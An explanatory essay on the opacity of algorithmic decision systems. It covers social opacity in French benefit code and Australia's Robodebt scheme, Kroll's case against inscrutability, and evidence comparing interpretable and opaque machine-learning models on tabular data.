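The schemes are less tidy than the table suggests. None of them fits well when an organisation no longer knows how its own system works. Chesterman's complex opacity comes closest, but he assumes that an expert is available to explain the system. Müller's account of shallow opacity applies only where the institution could easily find the reasons.

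"Social opacity" has no agreed definition. Here it means opacity that comes from the setting: secrecy, explanations that people cannot use, or an organisation that cannot account for its own system. This is wider than what Berente and colleagues call a lack of interpretability. These obstacles belong together because in each case somebody could state the system's logic, or reconstruct it with enough work. The remedy therefore has to change what people and organisations do, because a different type of model would not help.

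### Finding the obstacle

Someone who has to explain a decision, or judge an explanation, can ask five questions to look for what makes the decision hard to understand. The first questions are about the model, and the later ones are about the affected person and the world around her.

| Question | What a "no" implies | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developers state why the system gave this output? | Technical opacity | A simpler model, if it is accurate enough, or a post-hoc explanation that somebody has checked |
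| Do the people who know the logic disclose it to those who need it? | Secrecy | Disclosure, under a legal duty or a court order if necessary |
| Can the deployer's staff give the explanation? | A gap inside the organisation | Training and documentation, or reconstruction of the logic if nobody knows it any more |
| Can the affected person use the explanation? | A failure of communication | An account written for her purpose and tried out on people like her |
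| Does the system contain the answer to her question? | The reason lies in a policy, in the law, or in how the data came about | An account of those matters by whoever is responsible for them |

The later questions still matter after an early "no", because a system can be opaque in several ways at once. A lender's neural network can be both unreadable to its developers and a trade secret, and the staff may know nothing about either. If the lender later replaces it with a readable model, the secrecy and the staff's ignorance remain.

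Developers can answer "yes" too easily, because knowing a system's logic can mean several things. *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* describes three kinds of transparency distinguished by the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran in a particular case, including the hardware and data. Each can exist without the others. A developer who answers that the lender adds up the outputs of 500 decision trees has shown only functional transparency. The applicant needs to know about her own run, including the version of the model and the income figure it received.

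If nobody kept those details, the developers cannot explain her result, but the cause is not technical opacity. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) points out that developers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that needs randomness. When they fail to, he attributes it to poor engineering.

Outsiders can easily mistake secrecy for technical opacity, since a company that does not want to disclose its model may describe it as too complex to explain. One test is whether an independent expert with full access could state the logic. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*, for example, describes an algorithm that the French family benefits agency, CAF, has used since 2010 to rank benefit recipients by alleged fraud risk. Investigators look into more than 100,000 flagged people a year, nearly seven in ten of them because of a high score.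 Recipients had little insight into their scores, but the logic existed in a form that outsiders could analyse, and the campaign group La Quadrature du Net eventually published the source code with a list of the variables and their weights.

Disclosure can also be partial. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes the program that calculates French income tax. Most of the tax law is written as rules in a special-purpose language called M, but a further 35,000 lines of code that drive the calculation had not been released. Anyone checking a tax bill from the rules alone was missing part of the procedure.

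Within an organisation that deploys a system, the useful distinction is between knowledge that has not reached front-line staff and knowledge that nobody there has. Training can fix the first problem, but it cannot teach staff a logic that no one in the organisation can explain. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) reports that Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as it stood in 2025, obliged organisations to assess their staff's competence and develop suitable teaching.

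An explanation may reach the affected person and still be useless to her. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues quote a 2021 finding by Bauer and colleagues that most current designs meet the demands of developers, not eventual users, who know their field but not the technology. An affected person often knows neither, so a full printout of the lender's 500 trees would not help her find a wrong income figure.

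The last question identifies explanations that are correct and clear but about the wrong thing. The household that missed the heating grant can follow the program's steps, but only the council can explain why there is an age limit.

### Benefit rules that agencies could not explain

Simple rules do not protect against social opacity, as the French welfare system shows. French benefit recipients have strong rights on paper. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) explains that people can obtain the data behind a public authority's algorithmic decision, all the parameters and weights applied to their case, and the operations performed. But an authority can provide this information in a useful form only if it understands its own program.

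Berkouk and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the computer scientist Denis Merigoux on administrations that could not do this. Their systems consisted of ordinary rules for calculating benefits. The obstacles were essentially organisational. The code was several decades old, and programmers had added each change in the law as a new layer until the code as a whole was no longer interpretable.

An invented example shows how layers produce this result. A council pays a heating grant of 200 euros. One reform adds 10% for rural households, and a later reform caps the grant at 210 euros. If the program applies the supplement first and then the cap, a rural household gets 210 euros. If it applies the cap first, the cap has no effect and the supplement raises the grant to 220 euros. Neither reform mentions the other, so the programmer who added the second layer had to choose an order, perhaps without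 noticing the choice. Twenty years later, a clerk who finds both reforms in the statute book may still be unable to explain the payment.

Real benefit law is much more complicated. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for legal texts and uses French family benefits as a case study. Parliament and governments have regularly amended the conditions for almost a century, and the rules now fill 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. An exception for overseas territories lifts the income cap for families with one child. When the team compared its program with the official online simulator, it could not check cases with a child in the custody of social services, because the simulator left them out.

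Housing benefit was harder to study because the researchers had no access to Cristal, the source code of the official calculation. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani instead wrote a replica from the legal texts and met the officials who draft housing law. They identified three kinds of small choice that developers make unnoticed when they turn law into code, which they call imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation. They also found that the administration had no overall view of this area of law and that errors in published texts were a normal part of the work. The agency's program was therefore opaque for two social reasons, because outsiders could not see it and because insiders had no complete picture of the law it was meant to apply.

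The replica shows that reconstruction is laborious but feasible. Merigoux (2022) reports in slides from a talk that turning 106 pages of legislation into 7,000 lines of code took 50 hours of joint work by a lawyer and a programmer, plus 120 hours of legal research and programming. He puts the total at one and a half to two months of one person's work. The team placed each piece of code beside the legal text it implements, in a single 285-page document, so readers can see which provision each step comes from. This preserves more of the justification than MYCIN's rules did, though it goes no further than the statute. The replica explains what the law requires, which is not necessarily what the official program does, so the agency would have to compare the two to explain an actual payment.

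### Robodebt: a short calculation with no basis

In France, the difficulty was to find out what the rules did. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation that fits in one sentence, and it went wrong for other reasons. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used automated checks to look for benefit overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The program compared the income people had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered longer periods, so the department used income averaging, dividing the annual figure by 26 and treating the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

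For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13, and truthfully reports no income each time. Averaging her income over the year gives her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she had no work.

Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. With no income, she was entitled to the full A$500, but an income of A$1,000 would have reduced this to A$50 (500 − 0.5 × 900). The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and a total debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

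Such errors do not cancel out even for someone who was on the benefit rolls all year. Her true entitlement would have been nothing while she worked and A$500 a fortnight afterwards, A$6,500 in total. Averaging gives 26 × A$50 = A$1,300, so the false debt is still A$5,200. The benefit reaches zero at an income of A$1,100, so the last A$900 of each A$2,000 wage made no difference to it. Averaging moves this income into fortnights in which it reduces the benefit. The method is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly vary. Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the public inquiry, notes in The Conversation that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

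That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The Commission also called the automation extremely rigid because it could do only what fixed business rules laid down (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

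None of this was technically opaque. A developer could state the logic, and a recipient who knew that A$1,000 was an average could see the flaw immediately. But seeing the flaw did not settle her case. The LSJ, a law society's journal, reports the criticism that the scheme shifted the burden of proof from the benefits agency to the recipient. A recipient might therefore have had to find five-year-old payslips to disprove a debt that the agency had never established.

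The most important missing answer concerned the law rather than the program. The law required an official to be satisfied that a person had been overpaid in a particular past fortnight, which an annual total cannot show. According to the Commission, officials before Robodebt had used averaging fairly seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement. Passages of its report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia indicate that internal legal advice under Robodebt seems to have relied instead on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The Commission called this an "extraordinary assumption".

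The government also had warnings. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The department did not stop raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019. An explanation can expose an error, but someone with authority has to act on it. In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better than they address the structural causes of such schemes.

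### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Robodebt supports Kroll's general argument that no computer system is wholly inscrutable and that claims to the contrary are often an excuse. People build and deploy a system for a purpose, and at some point they decide that it is good enough for that purpose. They must have had grounds for that decision, and others can ask for those grounds even if nobody can follow the computation. Kroll considers it a category error to call the system inscrutable, because this treats a machine as answerable for choices that its designers and operators made. He sees opacity as a product of the power that those people have over everyone else.

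Kroll uses online advertising as an example. It is hard to tell why a company showed a particular advertisement to a particular person at a particular moment. The company still spends heavily on the system because it has measured clicks and profits and knows that the system serves its purpose. If the company cannot explain why it showed a single advertisement, that is because it chose not to build a system that could. Kroll does not accept complexity as an excuse either, since aircraft systems are complex and still come with strong guarantees of safety.

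He proposes two ways to understand a system without tracing its computation. One is to examine its design, which he calls intensional understanding. A reviewer asks who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered, why they rejected them, and how anyone knows that the finished system meets the requirements. The developers' tests are especially useful because they record what the system was supposed to do. For Robodebt, the last question would have been enough, because a few test cases with irregular earnings, such as that of the woman who lost her job, would have shown that the calculation failed.

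A design review can also lead people to reject a model that performs well. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Clothing quality may correlate strongly with income, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. A lender can discover that the model relies on clothing and discard it without knowing how its parameters produce any one score.

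The other way is to measure inputs, outputs and outcomes, which he calls extensional understanding. Outsiders can sometimes do this even when a company keeps the design secret. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll attributes the gap to a combination of racial differences in arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone.

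An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those rated "high" and 20% of those rated "low" are arrested again. In group A, the program rates 500 people high, and 200 of them are not arrested again. Neither are 400 of the 500 rated low, so 200 of the 600 people who are not arrested again, or 33%, had a high rating. In group B, the program rates only 200 people high, and by the same arithmetic, 80 of the 720 people who are not arrested again, or 11%, had a high rating. This calculation does not use the program's formula. Records of past cases revealed the disparity, which a defendant could not have learned about from a complete account of the formula.

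Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of trained models are generally hard to understand, and that there are mathematical limits on what anyone can prove about a program. He also concedes that people reviewing a system often cannot get information about its design, though that information almost always exists, and that an outside audit may reveal harm without revealing its cause. But he argues that a deployer always has something to disclose despite these difficulties, and that using a system without adequate grounds is malpractice.

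*Transparency as design publicity* proposes that organisations publish the design of their algorithms in a form that lets the public judge whether the resulting decisions are justified. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that the opacity of deep learning is often irrelevant because many decision systems use decision trees and similar models.

### What full access leaves unexplained

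The argument is weaker when an affected person asks about her own case. Suppose a lender discloses the purpose of its model, the alternatives it rejected, and tests in which the model was right for 84% of applicants. This information is very useful to a regulator, but an applicant still does not know whether the model was right about her, or what she would have to dispute to find out.

Kroll acknowledges the gap but does not think an individual right to explanation would close it. He argues that such a right misses effects on whole groups, and that the explanations it yields often fail to give understanding. They can be "just-so" stories that make a wrong result look plausible. He is right about the groups, as the COMPAS figures show, but a court that sentences a defendant owes that defendant reasons. Chesterman argues more generally that legal decisions have to rest on an assessment of the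 individual case, not on a forecast from many others. The disagreement is partly about whether the deployer has to justify the use of the system or the result for this person. When a decision has serious consequences, the deployer should have to justify both.

In Müller's standard opacity, even insiders lack the second justification. The network's training has found patterns, and the programmers can inspect every parameter but still cannot explain the output. Recent evidence of this comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had complete access to their own language models but at some points could not make sense of the words their method returned. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects the problem to grow and doubts that people will be able to demand an explanation for every prediction of a very large model.

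Müller is inconsistent about how permanent standard opacity is. He writes in one place that it also concerns what experts can know after research, and in another that an expert may be able to overcome it. The second view fits the facts better, since researchers have traced small circuits in networks that nobody could interpret before. Technical opacity is best treated as a finding about a particular model and question, given the methods available at the time. A deployer that claims a model is technically opaque should be able to say which methods it tried.

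Deep opacity is different in kind because it concerns what can be learned from data, so no progress in interpreting networks would remove it. Müller mentions hospital monitors for premature babies, whose readings staff used for alarms and then mostly discarded. When researchers analysed the full stream, they found signs of life-threatening conditions that appeared before any symptoms. No one who looked at the readings beforehand could have known that they contained this information. Similarly, even a perfect expert cannot list everything that data about a loan applicant's phone might reveal about her before anyone has analysed it or combined it with other data.

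This affects consent more than it affects the explanation of a finished decision. Even an honest lender cannot tell an applicant everything she is agreeing to when it asks to use her phone data. For the same reason, it cannot guarantee that a data set without names will stay anonymous. A rare nationality may be enough to identify someone.

The remedies Müller discusses limit what the data can reveal, because nobody can explain that in advance. In one of them, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails answer yes or no at random. If 30% of people would truthfully say yes, about 40% will say yes: 15% from the truthful half and 25% from the random half. An analyst who knows the method can subtract the 25 points and double the remainder to recover the 30%, but cannot tell whether any one person's "yes"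 is true. This protects people in surveys and in some training data, but it cannot help with the loan decision itself, because the lender needs the applicant's actual answers.

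## Deciding whether a task needs an opaque model

A lender no longer has to deal with technical opacity if it can replace its opaque model with an equally accurate interpretable one. To find out whether it can, its developers train good models of both kinds on the same data, test them on the same cases, and compare how many wrong decisions the best model of each kind makes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so they cannot know what they gain from the opaque one.

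### Choosing the measure and the test cases

Biecek (2022), in *Performance, Opaqueness, Consequences, and Assumptions*, lists questions for developers to answer before they collect data. Four concern performance: which measure is right, which data will test the model, how to monitor the model in use, and how well it must perform to justify using it. He recommends setting that minimum in advance because people who have spent a long time on a weak model are tempted to use it anyway.

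Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is often a poor measure. If 80% of a lender's borrowers repay, a program that approves everyone is 80% accurate, so a model that is 85% accurate improves on it by only five points. Accuracy also ignores limits on what the deployer can do. A school that can tutor only a quarter of its pupils needs to know what share of the quarter with the highest risk scores would fail without tutoring. This share is called the precision at 25%, and errors among the other pupils do not affect it.

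The test cases should resemble the cases the model will be used on. Biecek warns that test cases set aside at random are often too similar to the training data and make the model look better than it is. A lender could train on loans from 2020 to 2023 and test on loans from 2024. Even then, the lender only knows whether the people it lent to repaid, so it can learn little from the test about the kind of applicant it has always refused.

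### The models to compare

Interpretable models deserve as much effort as opaque ones. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate. Newer methods search much harder for a small model that fits the data well.

A sparse rule list is a short series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. It looks like a rule-based system, but an algorithm chose the rules from data. Rudin describes one such algorithm, CORELS, which looks for the list with the lowest value of:

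share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer sets λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS produced a list of three rules from criminal records in Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else.

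In a scoring system, each fact about a person adds or subtracts a small whole number of points. Doctors have long devised such systems by hand, but RiskSLIM, another algorithm Rudin describes, uses data to choose the points. Its model for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison has five items. For example, being 18 to 24 adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. Totals run from −1 to 4, and the published risks match the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − total)). A 45-year-old with no prior arrests has a total of −1 and a risk of 11.9%, while someone with a total of 4 has a risk of 95.3%.

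A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. For a lender, it might be:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(moved, new job)

Each f is a curve that training fits to the data, and a loan officer can view it on a chart. The income curve might rise steeply up to 2,500 euros a month and then level off. The last term covers two features together, so it can represent cases like the earlier one, where moving house lowered repayment only for people who kept their jobs. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes the Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern version that fits its terms by combining many simple models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models are weakest when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many features.

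All these models have to stay small, and how small depends on who will read them. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* limits rules for injured children to fewer than ten logical steps so that a doctor can apply them on the spot.

The opaque models must be strong too. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, boosted trees (sums of many decision trees) generally do better than deep neural networks on tabular data. A developer who compares an additive model only with a neural network may therefore underestimate how much better an opaque model could do. Tabular foundation models are newer candidates. These large networks are trained in advance and make predictions for a new table from the examples supplied with it.

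An opaque model can be useful even if nobody deploys it. Rudin recommends using opaque models to find out what level of accuracy is achievable. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which interactions an additive model should contain. In both cases, the deployer can still base its decisions on a readable model.

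### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose a lender tests its best interpretable model and its best opaque model on the same 10,000 past loans, which neither model saw in training. The interpretable model is right about 85% of them and the opaque one about 86%. They disagree on 500 loans, and the opaque model is right about 300 of those:

| | Opaque model right | Opaque model wrong |
|---|---|---|
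| Interpretable model right | 8,300 | 200 |
| Interpretable model wrong | 300 | 1,200 |

The 9,500 loans on which both models are right or both are wrong don't show which is better. That leaves the 500 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and each model would win about 250. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

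(300 − 200)² ÷ (300 + 200) = 20

If the two models were equally accurate, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of tests, and a split at least as uneven as 300 to 200 would occur in about one test in 100,000. The lender therefore has strong evidence that the opaque model is more accurate.

Now suppose the lender has only 1,000 test cases and gets the same percentages. The models disagree on 50 loans, which split 30 to 20, and the statistic is 10² ÷ 50 = 2. Fifty coin tosses give a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the test does not establish that one model is better or that the two are equally good. A 95% confidence interval for the opaque model's advantage runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.4 points in the larger test.

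Testing both models on the same borrowers made the comparison more precise. If the lender had tested each model on a different 10,000 loans, chance differences between the two groups of borrowers would have added noise, and the corresponding statistic would have been about 4, only just above the usual threshold.

### Turning the gap into wrong decisions

A difference can be statistically clear and still too small to matter. In the larger test, the opaque model makes 100 fewer errors per 10,000 decisions, with an interval of 56 to 144. The lender has to judge whether this gain justifies giving up a model that its staff and applicants can follow. It should decide beforehand how large a gain would be enough, or it may be tempted to choose a threshold that suits the model it already prefers.

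The total can also hide who benefits. The errors might divide like this:

| Error | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses someone who would have repaid | 600 | 700 |
| Lends to someone who does not repay | 900 | 700 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,400 |

The lender avoids 200 bad loans and loses 100 good customers, which is probably profitable. Applicants face a sixth more wrongful refusals and get a worse explanation when they are refused. Some of the change in errors may be due to a stricter cut-off rather than the model itself. The developers can check by adjusting the cut-offs until both models refuse the same number of people, then counting the errors again.

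Tests on clean records also miss mistakes made when a model is in use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With five entries, it is 5%. Many errors will not change the result, but a defendant can check five entries and is unlikely to check 130. An opaque model that needs more data can therefore lose some of its measured advantage when people enter that data by hand.

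### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that organisations should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of using opaque ones and trying to explain them. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features. She has worked on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit, and reports that she has not yet found a high-stakes task that needed a fully opaque model, though she allows that one may exist.

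One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using cable records that go back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. The most accurate final models were sparse. In this case, interpretability improved accuracy, which researchers cannot see if they run each algorithm only once on a finished dataset.

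Another example is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on the data.

Rudin's best-known comparison found that COMPAS and the three CORELS rules have similar rates of each type of error on the Florida data. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about technical opacity because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand and its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that a short public rule list can match a long secret questionnaire. She also cites better evidence on her main point, from studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning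 methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

Rudin also argues that a readable model is easier to combine with facts outside the data. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who could see the list of inputs would notice the omission and could allow for it. A judge using a black box cannot easily tell whether the score already includes a given fact, and may count it twice or not at all.

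She proposes two possible legal duties. The stricter one would forbid organisations to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For the stricter duty, a regulator would have to define "equally well" by specifying how large a gap matters and how many cases a test needs. If the law instead treated models as equal whenever a test found no clear difference, the lender with 1,000 test cases would have to use the interpretable model, while the lender with 10,000 could keep the opaque one, even though the measured gap is the same. The weaker duty avoids most of this problem and would at least make organisations run the comparison.

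### Many equally accurate models

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. With a margin of one percentage point, the set includes both the lender's 86% model and its 85% one.

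She argues that many different models fit a limited dataset almost equally well, because the data cannot single out one best model. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some that simpler models can approximate closely. Some of those simpler models will then also be in the set, and they will be both accurate and interpretable. She suspects that large sets are common because very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data.

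The argument shows that such a model probably exists, but it does not give developers a way to find one. It is weakest when accuracy depends on very many faint signals, as in the earlier voting example, where no short list of signals came close to the accuracy of the full set. Developers still have to search, and if a thorough search finds nothing, that is some evidence that the task needs a complex model.

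A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for the people affected. The lender's two models disagree on 500 of 10,000 loans, so for one applicant in 20 the decision depends on which model the lender picked. A rejected applicant in this group can get a complete explanation of how the model reached its decision and still not learn why the lender chose it over the other model, which would have approved her.

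Charts of additive models have a similar weakness. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* notes that these models can show very different patterns even when their accuracy is similar. If the income curve levels off at 2,500 euros in one model and keeps rising in another, the lender cannot present either curve as a fact about borrowers. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

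### What comparisons on tabular data have found

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested the trade-off on two public policy tasks. One used the records of 1,044 Portuguese pupils to identify those likely to fail their final year. The other used 21,613 sales to identify houses near Seattle worth at least $645,000 for tax assessors to inspect. In both tasks, the team assumed that staff could handle a quarter of the cases. They treated XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, and the random forest, which averages many trees, as opaque, and single trees and linear models as interpretable. The best of the linear models was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

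| Model | Pupils: accuracy | Pupils: precision at 25% | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Single decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Baseline without learning | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The best opaque model was about one percentage point more accurate than the best interpretable model in each task, but the tasks differed in precision at 25%. For the pupils, logistic regression equalled XGBoost on this measure, so a school would gain nothing from the opaque model. For the houses, XGBoost was seven percentage points ahead of the best interpretable model. If the assessors inspected a quarter of the houses, about 5,400, using XGBoost would send them to about 380 more houses above the threshold. An authority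 that looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference. The study did not include rule lists, scoring systems or additive models, which might have narrowed the gap.

Results are similarly mixed across larger collections of data. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a study of nearly 100 standard data sets on subjects such as pricing, diagnosis and bankruptcy. In almost 70% of them, using a more explainable model did not reduce accuracy. This is a good reason to try one, although accuracy did fall in roughly three out of ten cases. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* likewise describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small tables.

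*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. It included no opaque methods, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing an interpretable one. For predicting a quantity, such as a price, Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best fairly consistently. For yes-or-no answers, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of the data did not predict which would do best. Decisions about people often take this second form, so a deployer has to train several interpretable models before concluding that none is good enough. Methods that explicitly search for small models also took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues add that a recent comparison of additive models, by Kruschel and colleagues, found strong evidence against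 a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### What a one-sentence rule cost a retailer

In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) measured the trade-off in money. He used data from a 2003 experiment in which an electronics retailer mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of the 176,961 customers on its list. Because the retailer chose the recipients at random, Zhang could estimate what it would have earned under any other mailing rule. He trained several opaque models on 80% of the customers, using about 150 features of their past purchases, and tested the models on the rest.

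He then looked for the most profitable rule that a shop assistant could say in one sentence. An algorithm started with the best single condition and added others one at a time. The three-condition version sends a coupon to people who bought many items at Christmas over the past two years and did not spend much in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday mailing.

| Mailing rule | Expected profit per customer |
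|---|---|
| Best neural network | $3.03 |
| Three-condition sentence | $2.80 |
| Causal forest (many trees) | $2.78 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

The sentence earned 23 cents less per customer than the best neural network, a loss of 7.5%, but slightly more than the causal forest, another opaque model. For a firm with ten million customers, Zhang estimates the loss at $2.3 million a month. He compares this with an expected fine of $2 million under European data protection law, assuming a penalty of 20 million and a 10% chance of enforcement, and concludes that the firm might prefer to risk the fine.

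The $2.3 million loss is an uncertain estimate. Only 3.6% of customers bought anything in the month of the promotion, so the test group had fewer than 1,300 buyers, and a few large purchases could shift the average. Zhang reports that with about three or more conditions, the difference between the sentence and the neural network was not statistically significant. The data are therefore consistent with a larger loss or with none.

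The two rules produced similar profits but selected different people, a practical example of a Rashomon set. Each sent coupons to about 18% of customers, but only 6.3% of customers would have received one under both, and the rules gave different decisions for about 24% of the list. Such differences matter little for a $10 coupon but would matter a great deal for a loan.

Zhang also derived a sentence from the neural network instead of directly from the data, but it earned only $2.59 per customer. He had to divide the training data between the two steps, which may explain part of the shortfall, but he also gives a mathematical reason. A rule that imitates another model inherits its mistakes, so it can at best equal the most profitable rule of the same length. Deployers who want a simple rule should therefore fit it directly to the outcomes they care about.

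In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang warns against assuming that simple rules are fairer. Depending on the data, a simple rule can discriminate more than a complex model because it cannot make finer distinctions between people. A comparison of the two should therefore include error rates for different groups as well as overall profit or accuracy.

### When people cannot use an "interpretable" model

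Most of these studies classified models as interpretable based on their form. Billa and colleagues used measures such as tree size, and acknowledged that many aspects of interpretability depend on human judgement. Their 16 methods include one that predicts from the most similar past cases and offers no general rule to read. Zhang requires his sentences to be simple enough for conversation, but he did not test them on customers. Customers would also need to know how much spending counts as "much".

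Bell and colleagues recruited 168 education workers for the pupil task and 168 property workers for the housing task. Each person worked with one opaque and one interpretable model, and everyone saw which features mattered most to the model overall. For the opaque model, some also saw a feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the output. Participants had to predict the model's output for a new case and name its most important feature.

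On average, participants did no better on either task with interpretable models than with opaque ones, and they rated the interpretable models as more confusing. People who saw a diagram of a decision tree often named the feature at the top as the most important even when it was not. The extra information seems to have distracted them.

This is good evidence that a readable form does not guarantee understanding, but it does not show that deployers can have the best accuracy and understanding together. The opaque model that participants worked with was the random forest, whose precision at 25% on the housing task was the same as the single tree's. Nobody tested people's understanding of XGBoost, which was seven points better. The tasks also measured whether people knew what a model would do, not whether they could judge its reasons. The participants worked in the field and were not the people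 whose house or school career was at stake.

The path a decision tree follows can also mislead as an explanation, because it may include conditions that aren't needed to explain the decision. Suppose a lender's tree first tests income. It refuses applicants who earn less than 2,000 euros a month if they missed more than two payments. It refuses other applicants only if they missed more than two payments and owe more than 50,000 euros. A woman with an income of 3,000 euros, debts of 60,000 euros and three missed payments is refused, and her path begins with "income at least 2,000 euros". Her debts and missed payments are enough to explain the refusal, since she would also have been refused with a lower income. *No silver bullet* shows that such paths can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. It recommends computing a correct explanation from which no condition can be dropped, which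 a program can do very quickly for trees.

### Raw data and gains that matter greatly

The case for interpretable models is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something. A single pixel in a photograph has no meaning on its own, so a short list of pixels would not explain a decision. Text and sound pose the same difficulty. The 2012 image network gained accuracy because it learned its features during training. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* accordingly places the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability mainly in deep learning.

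Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision but thinks some interpretability is possible there too. Her group added a layer to image networks that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, the network might match its throat and feathers to those of known sparrows, then compute a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin reports that the modified networks are about as accurate as the originals. The comparison is part of the computation rather than an explanation added afterwards. But the network's earlier layers determine what counts as similar, so a person can see that the model matched two throats without knowing whether it responded to their colour, their texture or the lighting. For language models, the sparse networks described earlier still need too much computing power to replace ordinary ones.

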